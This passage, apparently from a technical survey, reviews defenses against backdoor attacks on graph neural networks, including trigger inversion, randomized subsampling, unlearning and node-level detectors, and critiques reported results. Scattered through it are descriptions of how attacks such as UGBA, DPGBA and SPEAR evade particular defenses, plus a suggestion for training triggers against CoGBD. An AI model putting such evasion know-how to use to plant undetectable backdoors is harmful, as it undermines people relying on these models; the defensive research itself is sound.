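Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to graph classification. For each class, they searched for the trigger that moved clean graphs from the other class into it with the least total change to the features and connections of the overwritten nodes. The search also picked the position in each graph that required the least change. They ran it with 100 graphs per class on GNNs pre-trained on a large collection of molecules and transferred to a toxicity dataset. The attacker's target was class 1.

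Because there were only two classes, they replaced the outlier test with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions. The null hypothesis was that inputs need smaller changes to be classified as class 1 than as class 0, as expected if class 1 has a backdoor. A small p-value is evidence against this hypothesis.

| Search | Clean GNN | Fully connected trigger | One learned trigger | GTA |
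|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger for all graphs | $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1.0 | 0.18 | $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Same edges, features fitted to each graph | $5.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | 1.0 | 0.26 | $1.3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Edges and features fitted to each graph | $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.17 | 0.084 | $9.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The GNNs backdoored by the two attacks that use one trigger for every graph look different from the clean GNN, so the adapted method detects a fixed subgraph trigger. The GNN backdoored by GTA looks like the clean one.

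Xi and colleagues explain that GTA gives each graph its own shortcut, so there is no common one to find. But the search in the last row of the table also fitted the trigger to each graph, and it failed to detect GTA too. One possible reason is that such a flexible search finds small changes that work on any model. The changes needed shrank for every GNN, including the clean one, as the search became more flexible. Another possible reason is that there was little to find, if the code follows GTA's printed objective and leaves the GNN's weights unchanged. Anyone repeating the test should first try GTA's triggers on the clean model.

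A real defender would also find detection harder than the table suggests. Fixed triggers stand out only in comparison with a clean GNN, which the defender doesn't have. In the clean GNN, class 0 was easier to reach than class 1, possibly because 87% of the toxicity dataset belongs to class 0. A defender who suspected the class that was easier to reach would have raised a false alarm. The experiment covers one model per attack on one pair of datasets, so it is weak evidence about trigger inversion on graphs in general.

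### Recovering a trigger and unlearning it

Trigger inversion can also help remove a backdoor. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *No Matter What You Do*, a different group from the one that introduced SBA, do this for graph classification with a method called GCleaner. The defender has the backdoored model and a few clean graphs, and recovers a trigger in three steps:

1. Run GNNExplainer on each clean graph and pick the least important nodes.
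2. Train a small network, the generator, to write new features and edges over those nodes. The generator rounds each edge to 0 or 1 before the model sees it, but uses the unrounded value to compute gradients.
3. Adjust the generator until the model gives similar outputs for all the altered graphs.

The last step replaces Neural Cleanse's search over classes, so GCleaner doesn't need to know the target class or rely on an outlier test. This step uses a pattern that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured in backdoored models. The average similarity between the model's outputs for different graphs was 0.42 to 0.50 without a trigger and 0.79 to 0.91 with one. In a clean model, the trigger raised it only from 0.37 to 0.42. The printed loss has the wrong sign and rewards dissimilar outputs, so a reimplementation should follow the text.

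GCleaner then trains the model to ignore the recovered trigger. If $F$ is the model under repair, $F_0$ a frozen copy that the defender has fine-tuned on clean graphs, and $G'$ the graph $G$ with the recovered trigger, the main loss is

$$\big\| F(G') - F(G) \big\|_2^2 + \big\| F(G) - F_0(G) \big\|_2^2 .$$

The first term removes the trigger's effect and the second protects ordinary predictions. A third term compares heat maps, made with and without the trigger, of the nodes the model relies on. Against SBA on AIDS, the first term alone cut ASR from 95.84% to 9.74%, but accuracy dropped from 97.14% to 79.12%. Adding the second term raised accuracy to 92.41%, and using all three raised it to 95.37%, with an ASR of 6.64%.

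A recovered trigger's success rate doesn't predict how well unlearning will work. When the generator overwrote random nodes instead of the least important ones, its triggers still succeeded 82% to 100% of the time, about as often as when it overwrote the least important nodes. But after unlearning, the original triggers kept an ASR of 15% to 31% with random nodes, compared with 2% to 7% with the least important nodes. Random placement even produced model outputs closer to those of the real trigger in three of the four attacks. A benchmark should therefore judge trigger inversion by the ASR of the original trigger after unlearning.

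GCleaner may not need to find a close match to the real trigger. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues repaired models for the AIDS molecule dataset using only collaboration networks from COLLAB. The attack success rate fell to between 9% and 13%, and accuracy was 88% to 92%. They describe the recovered trigger as a universal perturbation that biases the model. Running GCleaner on a clean model would show how much accuracy a GNN loses when it is made to ignore such a perturbation and there is no backdoor to remove.

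GCleaner did best on AIDS when the attacker had poisoned more than 7% of the graphs, and it improved with larger triggers. Higher poisoning rates and larger triggers both make the backdoor easier to recover, so the hardest cases for this defense are weak attacks with small budgets, which many comparisons leave out.

### Purification removes evidence too

Input purification edits a test input to destroy a possible trigger before the model classifies it. A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is has to delete parts of the input at random, which also removes evidence the model needs.

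Suppose a node has uninformative features $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, the two ordinary neighbors $a$ and $b$ from the running example, and the extreme trigger neighbor $(0,\ 10)$. The defender makes many copies of the graph, keeps each edge in each copy with a fixed probability, and takes a majority vote over the predictions. The prediction is class B in any copy that keeps the trigger edge. In a copy without that edge, the prediction is class A if the node is still connected to $a$ or $b$, and a tie if it is connected to neither.

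| Chance of keeping an edge | Votes for B | Votes for A | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 28.8% | 51.2% |

In the second row, the defense works only because the defender deleted so much that about half of the copies contain no useful information. At the same setting, a node with 20 ordinary neighbors would lose all of them in about 1% of copies. Random deletion should therefore harm predictions less for nodes with many neighbors, so benchmarks should report purification results by node degree.

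Zhang and colleagues tried a more targeted edit on whole graphs. They searched each graph for the densest subgraph of the trigger's size and removed its edges. They gave the search the true trigger size, which was an advantage.

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers found | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Accuracy, before and after | 0.70, 0.53 | 0.69, 0.58 | 0.75, 0.59 |
| ASR, before and after | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.75, 0.74 |

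Accuracy fell by 11 to 17 points and ASR by no more than 7. The search mostly removed natural dense patches, which the model apparently uses to tell the classes apart. On the two-class datasets, some of the remaining ASR probably comes from the model's own errors.

STRIP, a detector for images, mixes an input with clean ones. If the prediction doesn't change, the input probably has a trigger that dominates the other content. Xi and colleagues didn't run it because they consider it hard to mix two graphs meaningfully. In graph classification, the defender could combine the input graph and a clean graph into one graph with two unconnected parts and classify that. GNNs accept such inputs, and pooling then combines the nodes of both parts, though this may not work well.

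### Randomized subsampling and the certified trigger size

Unlike purification, randomized subsampling comes with a proof. Zhang and colleagues make 100 copies of a test graph. In each copy, they keep a random 10% of the node pairs, connected or not, and delete any edges between the other pairs. The GNN classifies every copy, and a majority vote decides the label.

Suppose a graph has $s$ node pairs, each copy keeps $z$ of them, and the trigger changes $R$ pairs. The chance that a copy contains none of the changed pairs is

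$$q = \binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}.$$

Such a copy looks the same with or without the trigger, so the trigger can influence at most a share $1-q$ of the votes. If the leading class has a share $p$ of the votes on the clean graph, the worst case takes $1-q$ from it and gives it to a rival. The leader still wins if

$$p - (1-q) > (1-p) + (1-q), \qquad \text{that is, if } q > 1.5 - p .$$

A trigger of $T$ nodes changes at most $T(T-1)/2$ pairs. The largest $T$ that satisfies the condition is the certified trigger size, and no trigger up to this size can change the prediction. An average Twitter graph has 63 nodes and 1,953 pairs:

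| Pairs kept | Edges left (approx.) | Certified size if $p = 1$ | Certified size with 100 unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 103 | 4 nodes | 3 nodes |
| 5% | 51 | 5 nodes | 5 nodes |
| 1% | 10 | 12 nodes | 10 nodes |

The last column is lower because the defender estimates $p$ from only 100 votes. Even when they all agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.933. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the limit in the first row would rise from three nodes to four.

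SBA's default trigger on Twitter has 13 nodes, which is too large to certify in any row. Keeping fewer pairs raises the limit but leaves the GNN with about ten edges among 63 nodes, and it would be surprising if all the votes still agreed. The certificate is also conservative because it assumes that the trigger changes all 78 of its pairs, when it changes about 39 on average. With 100 unanimous votes and 1% of the pairs kept, the same inequality allows up to 54 changed pairs. Certifying the number of changed pairs instead of the number of trigger nodes would therefore cover the typical default trigger, if the votes agreed.

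In practice the defense did better than the proof guarantees. Zhang and colleagues' tables show ASR on Twitter falling from 0.82 to 0.35 while clean accuracy stayed at 0.69, though their text gives an ASR drop of 0.39 and an accuracy loss of 0.02. An ASR of 0.35 is a success rate of about 14% after correcting for how often a clean model puts triggered graphs in the target class. But when triggers were 30% of the average graph's size, the defense lowered ASR by less than 0.01.

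The GNN also trains on subsampled graphs, so it may learn what a thinned trigger looks like. A copy with 10% of the node pairs keeps about six edges of a 13-node trigger, compared with four in an ordinary patch of the same size. For a 19-node trigger, the numbers are about 14 and nine. The larger difference is easier to learn, which would explain why the defense fails abruptly.

Training on subsampled graphs is still necessary. Without it, clean accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.48, and the backdoored model had an ASR of 0.97. *PoisonedGNN* (2023) attacks GNNs that check circuit designs for malicious hardware. In its tests, randomized smoothing (the general name for this kind of voting) cut clean accuracy by around 75%, and the attack still succeeded every time. The GNN may have been trained only on complete graphs, which would roughly explain this result. With accuracy that low, the ASR is also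 weak evidence about the backdoor.

Xi and colleagues used a version that deletes whole nodes and sets some features to zero. Keeping fewer nodes lowered the ASR but also reduced accuracy. Their trigger has three nodes by default. If the backdoor requires all three, the trigger survives in 51% of copies when the defender keeps 80% of the nodes and 34% when they keep 70%. The defender therefore has to remove well over a fifth of each molecule before the vote reliably changes.

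Small certificates also occur in image classification. Zhang and colleagues cite an image study in which a related guarantee disappeared when the attacker changed three pixels. Their own certificate covers only edges, so it doesn't protect against SPEAR or the feature changes in GTA's triggers. It also assumes a fixed number of node pairs, which a trigger made of attached nodes changes.

### Anti-backdoor learning

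Anti-backdoor learning works during training and needs no clean data. The defender trains on the poisoned dataset and tracks each example's loss. Examples whose loss drops fastest are likely to be poisoned, since a trigger is an easy pattern to learn. The defender sets them aside and later raises the model's loss on them to break the learned link between the trigger and the target class. The method doesn't depend on coordinates or input size, so it can be applied to graphs with almost no changes.

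Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the defense against SBA, GTA, Motif-Backdoor and the 2021 attack that uses GNNExplainer to place triggers. The table shows their results on a GIN, averaged over the four attacks. Figures in brackets are losses in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Defense | Bitcoin | COLLAB | AIDS | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 80.4% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
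| Randomized smoothing | 29.3% (3.2) | 36.3% (6.5) | 64.9% (6.5) | 69.1% (7.2) |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 21.1% (4.3) | 26.5% (4.4) | 39.1% (1.4) | 14.5% (7.1) |
| GCleaner | 1.1% (1.1) | 3.2% (1.3) | 4.9% (1.5) | 5.5% (1.1) |

Anti-backdoor learning cut ASR by more than half on every dataset, but it was clearly weaker than GCleaner. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say this is because GNNs don't learn graph triggers especially fast. But GCleaner is based on their observation that backdoored GNNs learn poisoned data much faster than clean data, and these claims can't both be true. Counting how many of the graphs that anti-backdoor learning sets aside are poisoned would show which is right. If most of them are, the weakness must lie in the forgetting step.

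On Bitcoin, GCleaner has an accuracy of 67.88% and an ASR of 0.00% against SBA, but these figures don't show that the repaired model can still recognize the target class. About 72% of the Bitcoin graphs belong to class 0, which isn't the target. If the test set has the same mix, a model that always predicted class 0 would have about 72% accuracy and an ASR of zero. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues do report some loss of accuracy on the target class.

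The sample behind the AIDS results may be small. GCleaner's ASRs of 2.04% for GTA and 4.08% for Motif-Backdoor are 1/49 and 2/49 after rounding, and four of the other defenses' ASRs in the same rows are also multiples of 1/49. This suggests a single run with 49 triggered graphs, although the paper describes averages over five runs. One success in 49 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The gap between GCleaner and the other defenses is too large to be noise, but differences of a few points among GCleaner's own results mean little.

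### Fine-tuning and attention distillation

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues training the backdoored model on clean data. Distillation uses a fine-tuned copy as a teacher and trains the backdoored model to imitate it. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* compares the two defenses against the GTA attack on the PROTEINS dataset. The average attack success rate without a defense was 93.88%.

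| Clean data | Fine-tuning: GCN, GAT, GIN | Distillation: GCN, GAT, GIN |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.37%, 85.98%, 42.45% | 72.47%, 79.46%, 41.08% |
| 10% | 79.72%, 63.34%, 35.82% | 69.58%, 52.02%, 30.87% |
| 15% | 72.09%, 58.38%, 27.34% | 47.70%, 31.58%, 23.44% |
| 20% | 63.42%, 38.93%, 22.86% | 59.21%, 23.49%, 20.95% |

Both methods have limited success because a backdoored model already classifies clean graphs correctly, so training on clean data does little to change the weights that respond to the trigger. According to the paper's abstract, 20% clean data for fine-tuning, or 15% for distillation, is enough to bring ASR below 25%. In the table, this holds only for GIN, and the GCN's ASR never falls below 47%.

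PROTEINS has two classes and the undefended models' average accuracy was about 74%, so a clean model might well assign a quarter of the non-target graphs to the target class. The 20% ASR in the GIN results may therefore be as low as ASR should go. If a defense lowered ASR to 5% on this dataset, it would be necessary to check whether the model was avoiding the target class.

The paper's own defense, GraphNAD, adapts neural attention distillation, an image method that compares maps of where each layer of the teacher and the student focuses. GraphNAD instead compares representations of each GNN layer that are meant to capture features and structure together. It trains the student to match the teacher's representations and how they change from one layer to the next. With 3% clean data, the reported ASR is below 5% and accuracy drops by no more than five points. With public data from a different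 distribution, the reported ASR is below 10%.

It isn't clear why this works so well. The teacher is the backdoored model after fine-tuning on 3% clean data, and fine-tuning on PROTEINS with 5% still left ASRs of 42% to 86%, so the student is probably imitating a teacher that still has the backdoor. GCleaner avoids this problem because its teacher is given only clean graphs, while its student is also given the recovered trigger. Reporting the teacher's ASR next to the student's would show whether the matching itself removes the backdoor.

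### Giving each defender the same resources

These defenses assume different defenders, and a ranking that ignores this favors the ones with more resources.

| Defense | Starts from | Clean data needed | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Neural Cleanse | Trained model | 100 graphs per class | A suspected class |
| GCleaner | Trained model | 1% to 3% of the dataset | A repaired model |
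| GraphNAD | Trained model | 3% | A repaired model |
| Randomized subsampling | Poisoned training data | None | Majority votes, with 100 predictions per input |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Poisoned training data | None | A new model |

Defenders in node classification usually have no clean data, as in the setting of Pan and colleagues, so they can use only the last two defenses without extra help. A person can confirm the labels of a hundred images by looking through them, but false labels in graphs are much harder to spot. Of all the reasons for a poor fit, the difficulty of getting clean data most clearly comes from graphs themselves, and it affects both trigger inversion and fine-tuning.

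A benchmark can still include these defenses by giving every defender the same clean set, at sizes from zero to perhaps 5% of the dataset. The clean examples have to come from outside the test set. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues drew theirs from the test set, and 3% of the AIDS dataset would be 60 of its 400 test graphs. Prune and other defenses from the graph literature that delete suspicious edges can run under the same rules.

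## Testing defenses designed for graphs

Most defenses designed for graphs try to find the poisoned parts of the training graph. Each relies on a particular sign that a trigger may leave, and tends to fail against attacks that don't leave it. The table covers eight defenses for node classification. Entries marked "untested" in the last column are predictions based on how the defense works.

| Defense | Sign of a trigger | What the defender does | What gets past it |
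|---|---|---|---|
| Prune | An edge joins two dissimilar nodes | Deletes the edge | UGBA, SPEAR |
| GNNGuard | An edge joins two dissimilar nodes | Weakens or deletes the edge inside the model | DPGBA, and UGBA on some graphs |
| RobustGCN | A neighbor has an uncertain representation | Gives that neighbor less weight | All four attacks |
| OD | A node looks unlike the rest of the data | Cuts the node's edges | DPGBA, SPEAR |
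| RIGBD | A prediction changes when edges disappear | Trains against the node's label | SPEAR |
| DMGNN | A small change to the edges flips a prediction | Deletes those edges | Feature triggers (untested) |
| CoGBD | A node doesn't fit its neighbors | Cuts edges and trains against labels | None of the four attacks |
| PRAETORIAN | A node is easy to predict from its neighbors, or strongly affects them | Removes nodes and trains against labels | Feature triggers (untested) |

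### Prune, GNNGuard and RobustGCN

Prune deletes every edge whose two nodes have a cosine similarity below a threshold. In the running example, the trigger node $(0,\ 10)$ has a similarity of 0 to $v = (1.0,\ 0.0)$, so Prune would delete the edge between them. UGBA's generator keeps its trigger edges above a similarity threshold, so Prune is unlikely to delete them. The same paper introduced both methods, and UGBA was designed to evade Prune.

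GNNGuard applies the same test inside the model, during message passing, so it also acts on the test graph. Prune and OD can also be applied to the test graph, but Yang and colleagues use them only during training. A benchmark should report results for training-only and test-time use separately, because cutting trigger edges at test time can stop an attack even if the model still has the backdoor.

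Cutting edges can make a feature trigger stronger. In the running example, deleting both of $v$'s edges raises the weight of its own features from about 0.44 to 1. This may be why Prune slightly raised SPEAR's ASR on Cora (from 97.27% to 99.56%), Pubmed and OGB-arxiv in Pan and Chen's tests, though it lowered the ASR on Flickr.

RobustGCN represents each node by a normal distribution instead of a single vector. Its designers intended the variance to absorb adversarial changes, and the model gives less weight to neighbors with high variance. In the same tests, it did not bring the ASR of any attack below 86.86%. This is probably because the model learns the backdoor during training. Relying on trigger nodes helps it fit the poisoned labels, so their variance needn't be high.

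### OD and unusual nodes

Outlier detection (OD) trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph and cuts the edges of the nodes it reconstructs worst. The usual autoencoder is DOMINANT, which reconstructs the features and the adjacency matrix. On OGB-arxiv's training graph of about 135,000 nodes, that matrix has about 18 billion entries, so an implementation may need to split or sample the graph.

DPGBA avoids this sign by training its trigger generator against a detector. In Pan and Chen's tests, its ASR was still between 94.10% and 99.59% with OD applied. Here too, one paper introduced both OD and DPGBA.

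SPEAR succeeds against OD for a different reason. Its victims may well look unusual, but even if OD detected all of them, cutting their edges would leave the triggers in their features and the false labels in the training set. SPEAR's ASR under OD was 72.55% on OGB-arxiv and at least 90% on the other three graphs.

### RIGBD and random edge dropping

A subgraph trigger reaches its victim through one or a few edges, and without them the prediction should change. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, use this to find victims:

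1. Train a GCN without self-edges on the poisoned graph, so that each layer uses only a node's neighbors, and record its predicted probabilities $p_i$ for each labeled node $i$.
2. Delete every edge with probability 0.5 and predict again. If a node loses all its neighbors, give them back.
3. Repeat this $K = 20$ times and add up the changes, $s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}(p_i,\ p_i^k)$. The KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ.
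4. Sort the nodes by $s(i)$ and take the label of the top node as the target class. Go down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treat all the nodes above those two as suspects.
5. Train a new classifier $f$ that fits the other labeled nodes and avoids the target class on the suspects:

$$\min_f\ \sum_{i\ \text{suspect}} \log f(i)_{y_t} + \sum_{j\ \text{other}} \ell\big(f(j),\, y_j\big).$$

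In the running example, the average of $v$'s neighbors, including the extreme trigger node, is $(0.57,\ 3.43)$, which gives class B. Without the trigger edge, the average is $(0.85,\ 0.15)$, which gives class A. Dropping either of the two ordinary neighbors never changes the class.

With these settings, the trigger is very unlikely to stay in every copy. If it has one edge to the victim, that edge has about a one in a million chance of surviving all 20 rounds. If it has three edges, there is a 93% chance that all three are deleted together in at least one round. With only two rounds and a deletion rate of 0.1, a single edge would be deleted at least once for 19% of victims. Zhang, Lin and colleagues identified 17.4% of the victims at that setting, close to the calculated 19%.

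Even with so few victims found, the defense lowered DPGBA's ASR to 1.86%, because step 5 trains the model to ignore similar triggers. Removing the same victims and training normally left the ASR at about 80%. Removing every trigger isn't always enough either, since on Cora, DPGBA's triggers caused a GCN trained on clean data to classify 34.72% of test nodes as the target class.

The first sum in step 5 has no lower limit, since $\log f(i)_{y_t}$ goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. An implementation may need to limit how negative the sum gets so that it doesn't outweigh the clean examples.

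**Why RIGBD misses a feature trigger.** Suppose SPEAR raises $v$'s own second feature to 10, and $a$ and $b$ connect only to $v$. In the GCN without self-edges, $a$ and $b$ each take on $v$'s features $(1,\ 10)$ in the first layer and pass them back in the second. $v$ ends up with $(1,\ 10)$ as long as one of the two edges remains, and step 2 restores them if both disappear, so the prediction never changes. In a larger neighborhood the numbers would vary a little, but the trigger would not depend on any single edge. Pan and Chen dropped edges one at a time around SPEAR's victims and found that the victims' predictions changed no more than those of clean nodes.

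A clean-label subgraph trigger should also weaken the sign, because the nodes it is attached to already belong to the target class and their predictions may stay the same without it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues limit their defense to attached triggers, so it does not cover fraudsters who edit their own attributes.

If the scores contained no information about poisoning, the selection rule in step 4 would pick only one or two nodes on average in a graph with seven equally common labels. RIGBD should therefore do little harm when the scores are uninformative, and on clean graphs it lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. But the rule assumes a single target class. If an attacker used three target classes equally often and the victim nodes filled the top of the list, the rule would stop after about three nodes on average.

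Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that RIGBD keeps the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA at or below 0.34% on six graphs. They also prove that random edge dropping rarely changes a clean node's representation much, but their bound is too loose to help on sparse graphs. For a Cora node with two remaining neighbors, the bound on the probability that the change exceeds a distance $t$ is below 1 only when $t$ is larger than any possible change.

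The experiments are better evidence. On Cora, victims had an average score of 12.70, while clean nodes with one to three neighbors averaged at most 0.66. The gap was smaller on Texas, a heterophilous graph, where victims scored 4.10 and clean nodes up to 1.48. RIGBD still reduced DPGBA's ASR on Texas from 92.9% to 3.7%.

Some of the Cora figures probably come from single runs, although the paper describes them as averages of five. All three clean accuracies for RIGBD correspond to a whole number of correctly classified nodes out of 270 (226, 229 and 230), as do all 12 for GNNGuard, RobustGCN, randomized smoothing and anti-backdoor learning. Averages of five runs usually wouldn't. An ASR of 0.01% on Cora isn't possible even with five runs, because one success among about 1,350 triggered nodes is 0.07%.

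### DMGNN and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would change the model's prediction. For a victim that the model assigns to the target class, removing the trigger should be such a change. *DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu et al., 2024) searches for these changes with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise added to data.

The defender takes the original graph $G_0$ and randomly flips entries $a^{ij}$ of its adjacency matrix in $N$ steps, which produces increasingly noisy graphs $G_1, \dots, G_N$:

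$$q(G_n \mid G_{n-1}) = \prod_{ij} q\big(a_n^{ij} \mid a_{n-1}^{ij}\big).$$

A denoising network $D$ then reconstructs a graph $\bar{G}_0$ from the noisy version and the original node features. It trains on $\mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_d$, where

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log\Big(1 - f(\bar{G}_0)_{\hat{y}}\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_d = -\,\mathbb{E} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big(1 - 2\bar{\beta}_n + \tfrac{1}{N}\Big) \log D(G_0 \mid G_n).$$

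The term $\mathcal{L}_c$ is small when the GNN $f$ no longer predicts the original label $\hat{y}$ for the reconstructed graph. The term $\mathcal{L}_d$ keeps the reconstruction close to the original. Its weight falls as $\bar{\beta}_n$, the probability that an entry has flipped, approaches 0.5, because a graph with that much noise contains almost no information about the original. By default, $\lambda$ is 0.1.

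To find the target class, the defender checks which class the generated changes consistently push other nodes into. One node can have many possible explanations, so the defender samples again and favors those that the GNN associates with the target class $y_t$:

$$q_{y_t}(g_{n-1} \mid g_n) \propto D(\bar{G}_0 \mid g_n)\; q(g_{n-1} \mid \bar{G}_0)\; f(y_t \mid \bar{G}_0).$$

Here $g_n$ is the candidate explanation at noise step $n$. When the GNN's confidence in the target class reaches 0.9, the defender deletes the candidate whose removal makes a different class most likely.

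Without the sampling step, clean accuracy on Pubmed fell by more than 20 points, probably because the defender deleted many real edges. Clean nodes also have counterfactual explanations, and changing one edge is often enough to flip the prediction for a node with one or two neighbors.

The noise affects only the adjacency matrix, so DMGNN should miss feature triggers. In the example with SPEAR, deleting both of $v$'s edges would leave its features at $(1,\ 10)$, and the model would still predict class B. Sui and colleagues tested DMGNN only against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA. On the four usual graphs, they report an ASR between 0.5% and 2.5% with DMGNN, compared with 5.5% to 12.8% with RIGBD.

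The 1.4% figure for DPGBA on Cora is surprisingly low. DMGNN deletes triggers but doesn't train the model to resist them, and in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' test, even a clean GCN assigned about a third of DPGBA's triggered Cora nodes to the target class. Sui and colleagues used a GIN, which may respond differently. They may also have removed triggers from the test graph, so anyone reimplementing DMGNN should state whether they do this.

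Sui and colleagues criticize RIGBD for not restoring the victims' original labels, but they don't describe a step that does this in their own method either. They poisoned 3% of the training set. If that means 3% of the training graph's nodes, OGB-arxiv had about 4,000 victims, seven times the usual number.

### CoGBD and reconstruction error

CoGBD is Pan and Chen's defense, based on their finding that victims and trigger nodes tend to have low feature-based homophily. An autoencoder with a GCN encoder learns to produce two outputs for each node $i$, a reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$ of its features $x_i$ and a reconstruction $\hat{m}_i$ of its neighbors' combined features $m_i$. The error is

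$$e_i = \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \|m_i - \hat{m}_i\|_2^2 + \beta\, \|x_i - \hat{m}_i\|_2^2 .$$

The last term is large when a node's features don't match what the model predicts for its neighborhood. Most nodes are clean, so the autoencoder mainly learns clean patterns and reconstructs poisoned nodes poorly.

The defender marks the 3% of nodes with the largest errors as suspects. They cut the edges of unlabeled suspects, which may be trigger nodes, and keep the labeled ones as possible victims. A new classifier then trains on

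$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in V_L} (1 - s_i)^a\, \ell\big(f(i),\, y_i\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \in V_S} s_i^{\,b}\; \ell\big(f(i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $V_L$ contains the labeled nodes, $V_S$ the labeled suspects, and $s_i$ is a suspicion score. The weights limit the damage when the detector is wrong. Replacing them with equal weights lowered clean accuracy on OGB-arxiv by 1.8 to 4.6 points.

**The sign error.** The printed suspicion score is

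$$s_i = \sigma\left(-\,\frac{e_i - \mu_e}{\tau\, \sigma_e}\right),$$

where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the score changes. Because of the minus sign, a larger error gives a smaller score. The text below the formula states the opposite, that larger scores mean a stronger deviation from normal. The table shows what this does to the training weights when $\tau$, $a$ and $b$ are all 1:

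| Node | Score as printed | Weight on its label | Score without the minus sign | Weight on its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed victim, error 3 standard deviations above the mean | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Clean node, error 0.5 standard deviations below the mean | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

With the printed sign, the classifier would learn more from a missed victim's false label than from a clean node's correct one. Without the minus sign, the formula matches the explanation in the text and the weights in the loss. But the paper's introduction describes weights "inversely related" to the errors, which fits the printed version for the suspects. Anyone running the code should check which sign it uses.

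The definition of the neighborhood features also needs checking, because the main formula sums the neighbors' features while the appendix describes an average. With a sum, nodes with many neighbors would have large errors simply because their targets are large.

The 3% limit on how many nodes the defender can flag matters on small graphs. Cora's poisoned training graph has about 2,290 nodes, so the defender flags about 69. The attack poisons 160 nodes (40 victims and three trigger nodes for each), so most of them must go undetected. CoGBD's reported ASR on Cora is still 0.00%, so it doesn't need to find them all.

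On OGB-arxiv, Pan and Chen raised the number of SPEAR victims from 113 to 1,017. The share that CoGBD found fell from 99.07% to 76.59%, and the ASR after defense rose from 0.06% to 3.90%. With subgraph triggers, 1,017 victims mean about 4,070 poisoned nodes, almost as many as the defender can flag. A benchmark should test budgets that poison more nodes than the defender can flag.

Feature-based homophily may explain less of CoGBD's success than Pan and Chen suggest. On Flickr, SPEAR's victim nodes are almost as similar to their neighbors as clean nodes are to theirs, but CoGBD still reduced SPEAR's ASR from 100% to 0%. On OGB-arxiv, removing the homophily term from CoGBD's error left SPEAR's ASR at 0.00% but raised UGBA's to 54.16% and DPGBA's to 79.31%. The squared error also grows with the size of the features, so SPEAR's large changes to a few dimensions may be enough to expose the attack.

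An attacker who knows about CoGBD could add $e_i$ to the trigger generator's loss, just as DPGBA trains against an outlier detector.

### PRAETORIAN and two views of a trigger node

PRAETORIAN, from Yang and colleagues, combines two scores. To compute the internal-correlation score, the defender hides a node's features and trains an autoencoder to predict them from the rest of the graph:

$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\big(1 - \cos(x_i,\, x_i')\big)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = 3,$$

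where $x_i'$ is the prediction. A cosine similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and one of 0.9 gives 1,000. Trigger nodes can score high because the same generator made all of them, so the autoencoder learns to predict one from the others.

CoGBD treats nodes as suspicious when they are hard to reconstruct, and PRAETORIAN when they are easy. The two can still flag the same node because CoGBD uses squared error and PRAETORIAN uses cosine similarity. For example, if a trigger node has features $(0,\ 10)$ and the autoencoder predicts $(0,\ 5)$, the squared error is 25, which is suspicious under CoGBD, and the cosine similarity is 1, the most suspicious value under PRAETORIAN.

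The external-influence score measures how much a node affects its neighbors. The defender trains an ordinary GNN on the poisoned graph, hides node $i$'s features and compares its neighbors' predictions before ($y_j'$) and after ($\bar{y}_j$):

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \Big( \text{KL}\big(y_j' \,\|\, \bar{y}_j\big) + \text{JS}\big(y_j' \,\|\, \bar{y}_j\big) \Big).$$

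The JS divergence is a symmetric, bounded variant of KL divergence. In the running example, replacing the extreme trigger node's features with zeros moves $v$ from $(0.68,\ 2.58)$ to $(0.68,\ 0.08)$. If a softmax converts these values to probabilities, the trigger node's score is about 0.72. Hiding $a$ when there is no trigger gives a score below 0.01.

Neither score is enough alone. With three milder trigger nodes $(0,\ 2)$, hiding one moves $v$ only from $(0.45,\ 1.05)$ to $(0.45,\ 0.72)$, and the prediction stays at class B. Each node then looks fairly harmless, but the three should be easier to predict from one another. A single trigger node can't be predicted from other trigger nodes, but it needs a strong influence for the attack to succeed. Yang and colleagues argue that an effective attack therefore has to score high on at least one measure.

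The defender next combines the scores with adaptive weights and spreads them along the edges, so that a high-scoring trigger node also raises its victim's score. They sort the training nodes by the result, $\tilde{s}_{(1)} \ge \tilde{s}_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and cut the list at the largest gap:

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \big(\tilde{s}_{(k)} - \tilde{s}_{(k+1)}\big).$$

PRAETORIAN flags nothing if the scores don't separate clearly into two populations. Otherwise, it groups the nodes above the cut by label and ignores any group with fewer than five nodes, so an attacker with four or fewer victims might avoid detection, if so few are enough to plant a backdoor. The grouping also allows for several target classes, which RIGBD's rule does not.

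Finally, a new classifier trains on

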